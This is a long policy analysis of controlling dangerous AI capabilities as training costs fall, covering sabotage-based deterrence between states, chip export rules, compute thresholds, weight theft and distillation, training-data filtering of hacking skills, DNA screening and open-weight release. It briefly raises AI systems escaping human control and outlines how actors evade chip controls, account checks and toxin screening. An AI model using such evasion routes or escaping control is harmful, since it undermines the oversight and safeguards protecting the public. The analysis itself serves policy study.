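A saboteur needs to find the project. Suppose that training a model with a certain capability takes a 900-megawatt data centre today, and that better algorithms cut the necessary compute by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the same capability needs

*P*(*t*) = 900 / *g*^*t* megawatts

The table uses the fastest and slowest rates of algorithmic progress from the earlier cost estimates.

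| Years from now | Compute falls sixfold a year | Compute falls 2.52-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 MW | 900 MW |
| 1 | 150 MW | 357 MW |
| 2 | 25 MW | 142 MW |
| 3 | About 4 MW | 56 MW |

These figures assume that the training run always takes the same time, that chips use the same energy per operation, and that the state has the latest algorithms. More efficient chips would further reduce the power needed, while a state that lacked the leaders' secret methods would need more power than the table shows. A patient state could also hide its project more easily, because a run that takes three times as long needs only a third of the power. Wildeford and Delaney expect states may be able to split training between many sites or move it underground.

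The usual reply relies on the performance effect. A state that wants to lead will keep using its 900 megawatts rather than settle for a 4-megawatt project. After three years of sixfold annual gains, those 900 megawatts will do the work of 216 such data centres running today's algorithms. MAIM's defender stresses that a state should fear the gap between its own AI and its rival's, whatever level the two have reached. A country that repeats in a small building what the leaders did three years earlier is not close to dominating them, and any country that might do so still needs a huge and visible project.

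This is a good answer about domination. But the proposal's list of critical capabilities, as MIRI quotes it, also includes "highly sophisticated cyberattack" and "expert-level virology". Those are fixed levels of ability, and a state that is years behind can still do great harm with them. The same may be true of losing control of an AI system. If fully automated research becomes cheap, a small hidden project could attempt a recursion. It would have fewer chips for experiments and would probably progress more slowly, but nobody knows by how much.

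MIRI would set the danger line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, because outsiders can monitor both. Such a line would still have to move. At the faster rate, a limit on data-centre power meant to catch the capability in the table would have to drop from 900 megawatts to 150 within a year, and it would soon cover many ordinary data centres.

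### Agreeing where the danger line is

Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". MIRI adds that a developer can get closer to automated research without aiming for it, since any model that is better at programming is likely to also be better at AI research. Even developers struggle to predict a new model's abilities, and a foreign government would have to judge them from outside.

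Iskander Rehman, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, compares this with the first Soviet nuclear test. American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive traces on paper filters, yet some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the US monopoly was over. The first superintelligence will leave no comparable physical evidence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, which is harder than its authors acknowledge.

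Inspections would help, and the proposal suggests using the threat of sabotage to obtain them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond to activity it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasters expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no state has tested them by taking down the power grid. The comparison is weak, however, because a vague threat can deter an attack on the grid, which everyone would notice, much more easily than it can deter a rival's hidden research.

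As a last resort, they say, a state can use a mild act of sabotage to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. That works only if the rival notices the sabotage and understands the reason for it, which conflicts with keeping it covert.

An unclear line also makes it harder to assure a state that others will leave it alone if it holds back. A government that trains only commercial models can't be sure its rivals will leave it alone if they might mistake those models for the start of a recursion.

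### Would sabotage do enough damage?

Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so MIRI expects them to notice most interference and go back to a saved copy. Destroying hardware is also hard. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and AI chips come in different designs and belong to different operators, who can switch off the power when an attack begins. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

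Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

The size of the prize makes partial damage less useful. If a project costs *K*, succeeds with probability *s* and would then be worth *G*, a government that simply weighs the averages will attempt it when

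*sG* > *K*

If a government thinks superintelligence is worth 100 times what the project costs, sabotage must push the chance of success below 1% to deter it. MIRI points out that real leaders often dislike risk and might give up sooner, but that fear of a rival's success could also make them bolder.

Rehman and two RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also object that a state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping the project. The threat would push a rival away from the riskiest methods, especially a recursion, and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If the rival hardened its sites and refused to talk, others would learn something about its intentions. These are real benefits, but they fall well short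 of the original claim that "no power dares" to try for a monopoly.

### Escalation and a limited lifetime

The victim of sabotage might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and so never carry out a threat to sabotage American AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja's own example supports this possibility. If vague American threats have kept rivals from attacking the power grid, such threats may also deter attacks on American data centres.

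Mazarr fears that both sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, leading to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that states would be tempted to sabotage each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They argue that agreed steps, regular talks and inspections would make the sabotage less chaotic. They are right that MAIM doesn't create the temptation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for instance, warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. But a public promise to attack makes it more embarrassing for a government to do nothing when the evidence is poor.

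Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that MAIM could hold "for some years", until states can verify each other's conduct. Falling costs could shorten that period. Mild sabotage is possible only while the important work happens in a few poorly protected laboratories. If projects become small, scattered or well defended, a worried state may have little left to threaten except missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war most plausible when a state's rivals cannot credibly promise not to use advanced AI to dominate it.

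### How a leading state could show restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would keep that promise and not threaten their survival, even with an overwhelming advantage. The paper does not ask the United States to stop developing AI.

Diplomatic assurances prove little because they are easy to give. Gestures that require sacrifice help less than they seem to, because an aggressive government has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked before its AI is ready, so it would willingly make the same sacrifice to look peaceful. Governments usually keep public promises to protect their reputation, but a state that dominated all the others might no longer need a good one. Its leaders or their aims could also change in the meantime.

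A better signal would leave the state worse off if it later broke its word. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and recover them only if it kept its commitment. But it is hard to find assets whose loss would outweigh the gain from world domination.

The strongest option is to make the threatening act impossible. Developers could build AI systems that lack the relevant abilities or refuse to use them against other states' sovereignty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building guarantees into the chips, including an assurance that a state's AI development will not undermine others' nuclear deterrents. Patell and Guest note that this hardware may take several years to develop. They add that nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and that a harmless-looking research model might still help invent a weapon.

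Rivals would also have to verify that the AI systems they know about are safe and that no others exist. Falling costs make it much harder to verify that there are no others, because inspectors who could rule out a secret 900-megawatt project might miss one that needs only four megawatts.

Complete reassurance may be unnecessary, however. Rivals are unsure whether AI can give a state such dominance, whether the United States would get there first, and whether it would then attack them. If they put each of these at 50%, given the ones before it, the overall danger is

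0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

If several modest measures together cut the last figure to 20%, the danger falls to 5%. A preventive war might then look like the greater risk.

Mazarr would go further and have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Both would also harden and disperse their data centres, so that neither had to rely entirely on the promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want a more resilient AI industry instead of limits on progress. This approach is the opposite of MAIM, which depends on projects staying exposed. Resilience reduces the temptation to strike first, but dispersal also makes each side's work harder for the other to inspect.

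### When cheaper weapons threaten a nuclear deterrent

Falling costs could also give the leading state too large an advantage. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that high costs have protected this ability more than physical limits have. By the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to design and build, but only for the state with the best AI.

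That state could then afford radar and laser satellites to search for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop any missile that survived. More accurate warheads could be much less powerful, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions. Pimpale worries that leaders would be less reluctant to order such a strike.

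The argument turns on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other spends to defeat it. If a missile costs *m*, an interceptor costs *k*, and stopping each missile takes *n* interceptors, missile defence is the cheaper side when

*nk* < *m*

Pimpale supposes that a missile costs $1 million and that AI cuts the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, so even a perfect defence would only break even. If every missile released nine convincing decoys, *n* would be ten, and even the $100,000 interceptor would only break even, ignoring the cost of the decoys.

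Even a tenfold saving is ambitious. Pimpale bases it partly on the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. Eliminating all of that spending would make their products about two to three times cheaper. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, including materials and physical labour. Pimpale reasonably argues that the price of many components also largely reflects the cost of design and testing, and that military products require extra paperwork that AI could do.

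Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study technology and national security, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why they expect nuclear deterrence to survive. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy water that blocks radar. Missile trucks can move at night, under netting and among decoys. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed. Several of these countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI. Rehman adds that AI will also help the side that hides, for instance by running underwater drones that imitate submarines.

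The attacker must also hit every target at once, without a rehearsal. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a one in ten chance of missing at least one submarine would deter almost any leader.

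Lalwani accepts that a very rapid advance in AI could change the outcome, because rivals might have no time to respond. Pimpale's most convincing warning is that, even before anything is built, a government that merely believes its deterrent is in danger may expand its arsenal, prepare to launch at the first warning or sabotage its rival's AI. Pimpale doubts that the leading state would sign a treaty to prevent this, since only the weaker side would gain. Patell and Guest's work suggests that it might, because the leading state also gains if a frightened nuclear rival decides not to attack.

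### Responsibility for a released or stolen model

These threats all assume that a state controls the dangerous project. But private companies build most advanced models, and a model can leave the country if it is released publicly or stolen.

International law generally holds a state responsible for private conduct only if the state directed it, controlled it or adopted it as its own. But states have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm foreign countries. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had given no warning.

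By analogy, a government would be most exposed if it knew that a company was about to publish a model with a dangerous capability, had the power to stop it and did nothing. Governments will find it harder to plead ignorance as they test more models before release, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. But the analogy is far from exact, because a mine in a shipping lane has no peaceful use, whereas most people who download a model use it lawfully. No treaty forbids states from allowing such releases, and some governments encourage them. Rehman notes that the Trump administration supports open-weight models as a way to spread American technology.

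Theft is different because the thief bears most of the blame. The host government could at most be negligent, for example if it let a company keep dangerous weights on a badly protected network. Rehman observes that American laboratories work outside secure government sites, which makes them more vulnerable to espionage. Threatening to punish the host for every theft would encourage it to hide thefts, just as a similar threat would encourage a state to hide the loss of a nuclear weapon. Requiring the host to protect the weights and report thefts quickly would give it better incentives.

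The threat of holding a government responsible for an attack is likely to weaken as costs fall. When only one country's companies can build a model with a certain capability, the victim can plausibly argue that the attack would not have happened if that country had been more careful. Once developers in several countries have released similar models, each government can answer that the attacker would have downloaded a model from another country instead.

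## Controls on chips, model weights and physical materials

Supply controls can work even when nobody could identify or punish the attacker, because they make an attack more expensive to prepare. Kemp concluded that export controls on centrifuges mostly delayed states determined to enrich uranium. Controls on AI also mostly delay access to dangerous capabilities, and the length of the delay depends on how fast costs are falling.

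### How much time a control can buy

If the training cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* each year and a control multiplies an actor's cost by *k*, the actor has to wait until ordinary progress has cancelled the increase, which happens when *g*^*t* = *k*. The delay in years is therefore

*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*)

| Increase in cost (*k*) | Delay if *g* is 4.2 | Delay if *g* is 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
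| 2 times | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 times | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |

The delay is the same for rich and poor actors, and for cheap and expensive models. To double it, a government has to square the factor by which it raises the cost, for example from tenfold to a hundredfold.

These figures apply only to an actor who has to train the model. Making training ten times more expensive does not hinder someone who can download the trained model.

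A control lasts longer when it covers something whose price falls slowly. If an ingredient's price falls by a factor of only 1.2 each year, a control that raises it tenfold takes almost 13 years to wear off. This is a reason to control physical materials as well as computing.

### Chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the restrictions are meant to limit the compute that Chinese companies can use to develop and run the most advanced models. Sellers need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. The rules also bind many foreign companies, because they cover some goods made abroad with American technology. BIS can fine violators or cut them off from American exports.

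Chinese companies can try to evade the controls by smuggling chips, buying them through foreign subsidiaries, or renting them abroad. In July 2026 Kratsios, the US science adviser who accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, also accused it of obtaining servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using more GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, notes that US rules bar the sale of these chips to Chinese firms and that neither company responded to requests for comment. *White House* (Stan, 2026), an article in The Next Web, reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagrees with the White House.

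In November 2026 the US government extended the controls to rented computing. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers chips exported earlier for another purpose. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

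The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. BIS added these countries because it believed chips were being diverted through them. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legal status of earlier remote access are contestable, so it is unclear whether all such rental was already illegal.

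"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model with as much compute as Kimi K2.5, an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, in a little over seven months without exceeding the limit. It might also rent from several data centres, although data centres linked to work together count as one under the rule.

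If algorithms improve sixfold a year, in a year those 760 chips will do as much as roughly 4,600 do today. BIS would have to lower the limit every year to keep the same capability out of reach, and each reduction would affect a larger number of ordinary customers.

The controls' effect on Chinese developers is hard to determine. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading US systems although Moonshot had relatively limited computing resources. That could mean that the controls don't matter much, or, if Kratsios is right that Moonshot had some of the best chips, K3 is evidence only that the controls leaked. Nobody can observe how far ahead Moonshot would be with unrestricted access to chips, so the open-weight lag doesn't measure the controls' effect.

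Chip controls are even less effective against small groups, which need chips only to run a model. About 40 H100s, far below the limit on remote access, have enough memory to hold the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most of these groups would also be based outside embargoed countries.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra safety measures. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Lawmakers chose compute because developers can calculate it before training begins, when they can't yet know exactly what the model will be able to do.

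Many leading models now fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed some data on the company's model training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. The California law still covers a company that has trained at least one model above the threshold, but it requires transparency reports only for the models above it.

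The European threshold is ten times lower, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as systemic risks. Kimi K2.5 probably falls below even this threshold, though it nearly matches GPT-5.

A compute threshold meant to cover a fixed capability has to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A legislature is unlikely to amend a law every year.

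backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Kaplan's figure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Some plans assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If the best models need less compute than people thought, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figure covers only "most" Claude models, and that the most capable ones may well have used more. Compute thresholds may therefore still identify the very largest projects. They are much less useful for tracking a dangerous capability once the leaders have moved past it.

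OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a developer could not evade the limit simply by becoming more efficient. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems.

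Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's latest model, K3.1 Pro, as a version of Kimi K3 with much more of this later training. Its pretraining loss should therefore be the same as K3's, yet it scored more than twice as high on Moonshot's own hacking test. Regulators could detect such gains by testing capabilities directly, but they would have to wait until the model existed and could be stolen.

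### Theft and distillation

To keep others from copying a closed model, its developer must protect the weights. It can let fewer employees handle them, store them on isolated machines, and limit how fast data can leave those machines. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief would need about 28 days to copy out three terabytes of weights, which gives security staff time to notice. If better algorithms shrink a model of the same ability to a tenth of that size, it becomes cheaper to run, but a thief can copy it out in less than three days.

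Governments have mostly left companies to protect model weights. The EU requires adequate security for models with systemic risk, and California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. A US rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, a November 2026 rule formally removed the export category for model weights. That category covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have covered most of the Claude models of 2026.

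Distillation is harder to prevent than theft because the developer has to answer its customers' questions. It can forbid customers to train rival models on the answers, and it can look for accounts that ask unusually many questions and close them. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had a "sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation and switched between ways of reaching US models to avoid detection. He called legitimate distillation fair and objected only to covert copying. Even if everyone agreed on that principle, a company would struggle to enforce a contract against a foreign rival that hides behind other customers' accounts.

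Kimi K3 may have been bad at hacking because distillation had given it few examples of cyberattacks. If so, that protection lasted only a few months. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026 and by October had trained a version that solved nearly all the tasks in its hacking test.

### Accounts, identity checks and restricted models

Companies that host closed models can also control who uses them and for what. They can ask for proof of identity, monitor requests, and limit some capabilities to approved customers. These controls apply to anyone who rents the model, and the company enforces them by refusing requests or closing accounts.

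Monitoring alone produces many false alarms because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a company's ten million customers are planning an attack. A monitor that flags 99% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else will flag 99 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. The company can't report all of them to the police, but it can ask them for identification, or require it in advance from anyone who wants help with sensitive biology or hacking. Either step leaves fewer people to investigate.

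Attackers can get around identity checks with stolen keys or through resellers, as some criminals in Anthropic's reports did. They can also switch providers. Less than a month after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. With so few runs, that difference means little. GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, so attackers did not gain free use of the capability, but Anthropic no longer decided who could reach it.

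Access controls therefore work only until a competitor with weaker controls catches up. In hacking, open-weight models have recently done so within months. Access controls are less burdensome than a ban and can be lifted later, so a delay of a few months may be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

A developer that plans to publish its weights can't rely on accounts or monitoring, but it can try to leave a dangerous skill out of the model. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, though no law required it to. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do.

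Moonshot tested the effect on tasks that involve exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but the released model kept five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

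The likely reason is that exploiting a software flaw takes mostly the same skills as programming, which Moonshot had trained the model heavily on. The cuts also seem to have come late, since K3.1 Pro was built on K3 and would have kept whatever K3 had already learned about cyberattacks. By contrast, the filtering that Bengio and colleagues found so resistant to tampering keeps dangerous material out from the beginning.

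Outside testing by AISI found that, even after the cuts, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in December, becoming the first open-weight model to reach that level. Faisal reports that one of the simulated networks represented a small company with real-time antivirus software on every computer. AISI tested only the released version, so its results can't confirm how much difference the cuts made, but they do show that the cuts did not keep the model below the level the best closed models had reached in June.

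Even a more effective cut would have achieved little by itself, because an attacker could have used DeepSeek's open-weight model, which did better on the same test. Moonshot raised the cost threshold for hacking only if its model would otherwise have been the best available.

Filtering is probably more promising in biology. Detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses is a small part of what a general-purpose model learns, and most customers never need it. A developer could remove much of it without making the model worse at programming, though the model would become less useful to researchers who study those viruses. Someone could still train the missing knowledge back in, but they would need to find the right material and recognize it.

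### DNA and chemicals

Controls on materials also reach people who use an open-weight model at home, because they can't download DNA or chemicals. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. If part of the order matches, an employee checks whether the customer is a genuine laboratory with a good reason for the order, and can refuse it or alert the authorities.

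This screening has been mostly voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group usually said to account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity, have promised to screen. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to replace it, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

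Attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders, so screening 80% of the market stops fewer than 80% of them. Suppliers that do screen can also miss dangerous orders. In a test that the FBI approved, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were harmless by themselves and the researchers worked for a respectable institution, so the test is better evidence of how suppliers screen orders than of whether a stranger could have got the fragments. Still, a control that almost every supplier fails would do little to hinder an attacker.

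Cheaper DNA makes screening harder to sustain. Reviewing a suspicious order takes an employee's time, and as the price of DNA falls, the cost of that time becomes a larger share of what the customer pays. Suppliers that skip the review can then undercut those that don't, unless the law requires everyone to screen. Customers can also bypass suppliers by using small machines to make DNA in their own laboratories. Manufacturers can build screening into these machines and check who buys them, but they have to do so before selling them.

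AI can also help someone design a dangerous protein that doesn't resemble anything in the database. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* that they had used AI tools to redesign known toxins and other harmful proteins, and that screening software missed many of the redesigned versions. They worked with the software's developers on an update, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been dangerous. The update was also much quicker and cheaper than replacing a hardware control would have been, which suggests that screening can keep up if somebody is responsible for maintaining it.

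The law on chemicals is older and stricter. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. It bans chemical weapons and sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists according to how much legitimate use they have. Members must declare facilities that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals and must admit international inspectors. The Australia Group, a group of exporting countries, coordinates export licences for chemical weapon ingredients. EU law restricts sales to the public of some ingredients for explosives and requires shops to report suspicious purchases.

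These rules have gaps too. The convention's inspectors look for the quantities a state would need, but a small group needs much less and can buy from several sellers. A US programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in 2023 when Congress failed to renew it. Software can also propose toxic molecules that aren't on any list. The convention still bans using them as weapons, but a customs officer checking a shipment against the lists won't recognise them.

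AI has little direct effect on the price of most chemicals or laboratory equipment, so controls on them lose effectiveness slowly. A model can help an attacker find a substitute or write a plausible order, but the seller can still refuse. Screening orders for DNA and dangerous chemicals is the supply control best suited to a world where capable models are freely available, although it does nothing against cyberattacks.

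### Should governments restrict open release?

One argument for restricting dangerous releases is that nobody can undo them, so a government that waits for evidence of harm will act too late. Another is that restrictions would bind a few dozen companies, which are easy to identify and hold to the law, instead of millions of users.

Opponents argue that the danger has been exaggerated. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits a claim from a few weeks earlier that "the world would have been more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. Lambert thought there would have been more attacks but no sudden change in the level of risk. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had since made similar abilities available to everyone, and a month after its release there was little public sign of disaster.

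A wave of critical software flaws, which some people called "Black October", then made Lambert nervous about the claim, though Lambert largely stands by it. Lambert now expects a turbulent and expensive period in which companies have to change how they work with software. Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack. For instance, a criminal using the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 would still have had to get victims to visit a malicious website.

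A month without a disaster is weak evidence, since criminals need time to learn a new tool and victims often discover an intrusion much later. The wave of disclosures is also hard to interpret, because defenders report flaws in order to fix them, so a rising count can mean that software is becoming safer, more dangerous, or both. But Lambert is right that people who predicted a catastrophe made a testable claim, and by the end of October it had not come true.

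Restricting releases would also sacrifice some of the benefits of open-weight models that AISI describes. Researchers outside the leading companies would lose the most, because they can't study how a model works internally without its weights. A few companies and governments would control the most capable models, setting prices and deciding which uses are acceptable for everyone else. Some of those companies sell closed models and would profit from a ban on free ones. Their warnings about open-weight models may still be correct, but this financial interest is a reason to want evidence from public bodies such as AISI.

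The most practical objection to an American ban on publishing weights is that it would not bind the many developers who are abroad. The strongest open-weight models in the recent tests came from the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. If these companies match the best American closed models within four to seven months, keeping American weights private delays the spread of those capabilities by only about that long. A longer delay would need the cooperation of China's government, which might have its own reasons to agree, since criminals can use the same models against Chinese hospitals and banks.

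Developers often argue that a release should count as dangerous only if it adds to what people can already download. This standard is reasonable for a single model. By that standard, Moonshot did nothing wrong in publishing K3.1 Pro, since DeepSeek's model was slightly better at hacking. But if each developer goes only a little beyond the last, the capabilities people can download can still rise quickly, even though no single release adds much. On Moonshot's test, the best score among its own and DeepSeek's open-weight models rose from 33.3% for K3 to 85.7% for V4.1-Flash. A limit based on what a model can do, regardless of what rivals have released, would avoid this problem but would be useless if only some countries enforced it.

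The case for restriction is stronger in biology than in hacking. A model that finds software flaws also helps the people who fix them, and a fix can reach millions of computers within days. A model that helps someone make a virus is of much less immediate use to the people who would have to develop and distribute a vaccine. A narrow rule on models with serious biological capabilities would also leave most open-weight research unaffected.

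Governments could require outside testing before developers publish model weights, even if they reject a ban on publishing them. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, which left testers less than two weeks. AISI published its results on 8 December, when anyone could already download the model.

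## Using the delay to build defences

Controls on chips, model weights and materials mostly delay the spread of a dangerous capability, so their value depends on what people do in the meantime. Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It starts when experts can clearly see that a capability is coming, and it ends when the capability is widely available.

Toner agrees with advocates of nonproliferation that AI could make devastating attacks easier, that some people would attempt them, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she rejects their conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep capable models from spreading. She uses a comparison with uranium to illustrate that a government that tried would have to watch more people every year and would still miss more of them. Many supporters of open-weight models stop at this objection, but Toner continues because the danger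 remains even if controlling the models is hopeless.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping a new capability private for a while, a practice Toner supports. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting the capability sooner, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with biology. When OpenAI reported that one of its research tools was "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

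She doesn't promise that the strategy will work. Several threats might arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. The argument covers only misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control.

### Where society can interrupt an attack

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of five steps from a new capability to its effects on society. Its example is a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails.

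| Step | Example | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a capable general-purpose model | Leaving out the dangerous ability |
| Diffusion | A criminal gets access to the model | Gradual release, account checks |
| Use | The criminal sends convincing fake emails to an arms manufacturer's staff | Avoidance, such as hiding staff contact details or threatening prosecution |
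| Initial harm | An employee falls for one and the criminal copies secret files | Defence, such as staff training and tight limits on who can open the files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | Remedy, such as planting false documents among the real ones |

Supply controls act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues call everything that acts on the last three "adaptation", and a society's capacity to adapt "resilience". They compare supply controls and adaptation to two parts of climate policy: cutting emissions, which addresses the cause, and flood defences, which limit the damage.

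The framework fits the earlier formula for risk once it includes *H*, the average damage from a successful attack:

*expected yearly harm* = *N* × *p* × *s* × *H*

Controls on diffusion hold down *N*, the number of capable actors. Avoidance lowers *p* (each actor's yearly chance of attempting an attack), defence lowers *s* (an attempt's chance of success) and remedy lowers *H* (the harm from a successful attack). Halving *p*, *s* and *H* cuts the expected harm to an eighth if *N* stays the same. A rise in *N* from 100 to 10,000 would multiply the expected harm by 100, much more than cancelling that reduction.

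### Denial doesn't need a culprit

Bernardi and colleagues note that avoidance includes both classic forms of deterrence, since society can make misuse harder (denial) or threaten to punish it. Defences are a form of denial, so they work even when nobody can identify the attacker. Once a hospital repairs a flaw in its network, spies, ransomware gangs and teenage hackers can no longer exploit it.

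Remedies can also deter attacks. A company with good backups doesn't need to pay a ransom, so an attacker who wants money has less to gain. Backup power for hospitals similarly makes shutting down the grid less useful to an attacker who wants to kill people.

Falling costs make deterrence by denial harder, however. If an attempt costs *c* and a success is worth *G*, an attacker who doesn't fear punishment will keep trying as long as

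*sG* > *c*

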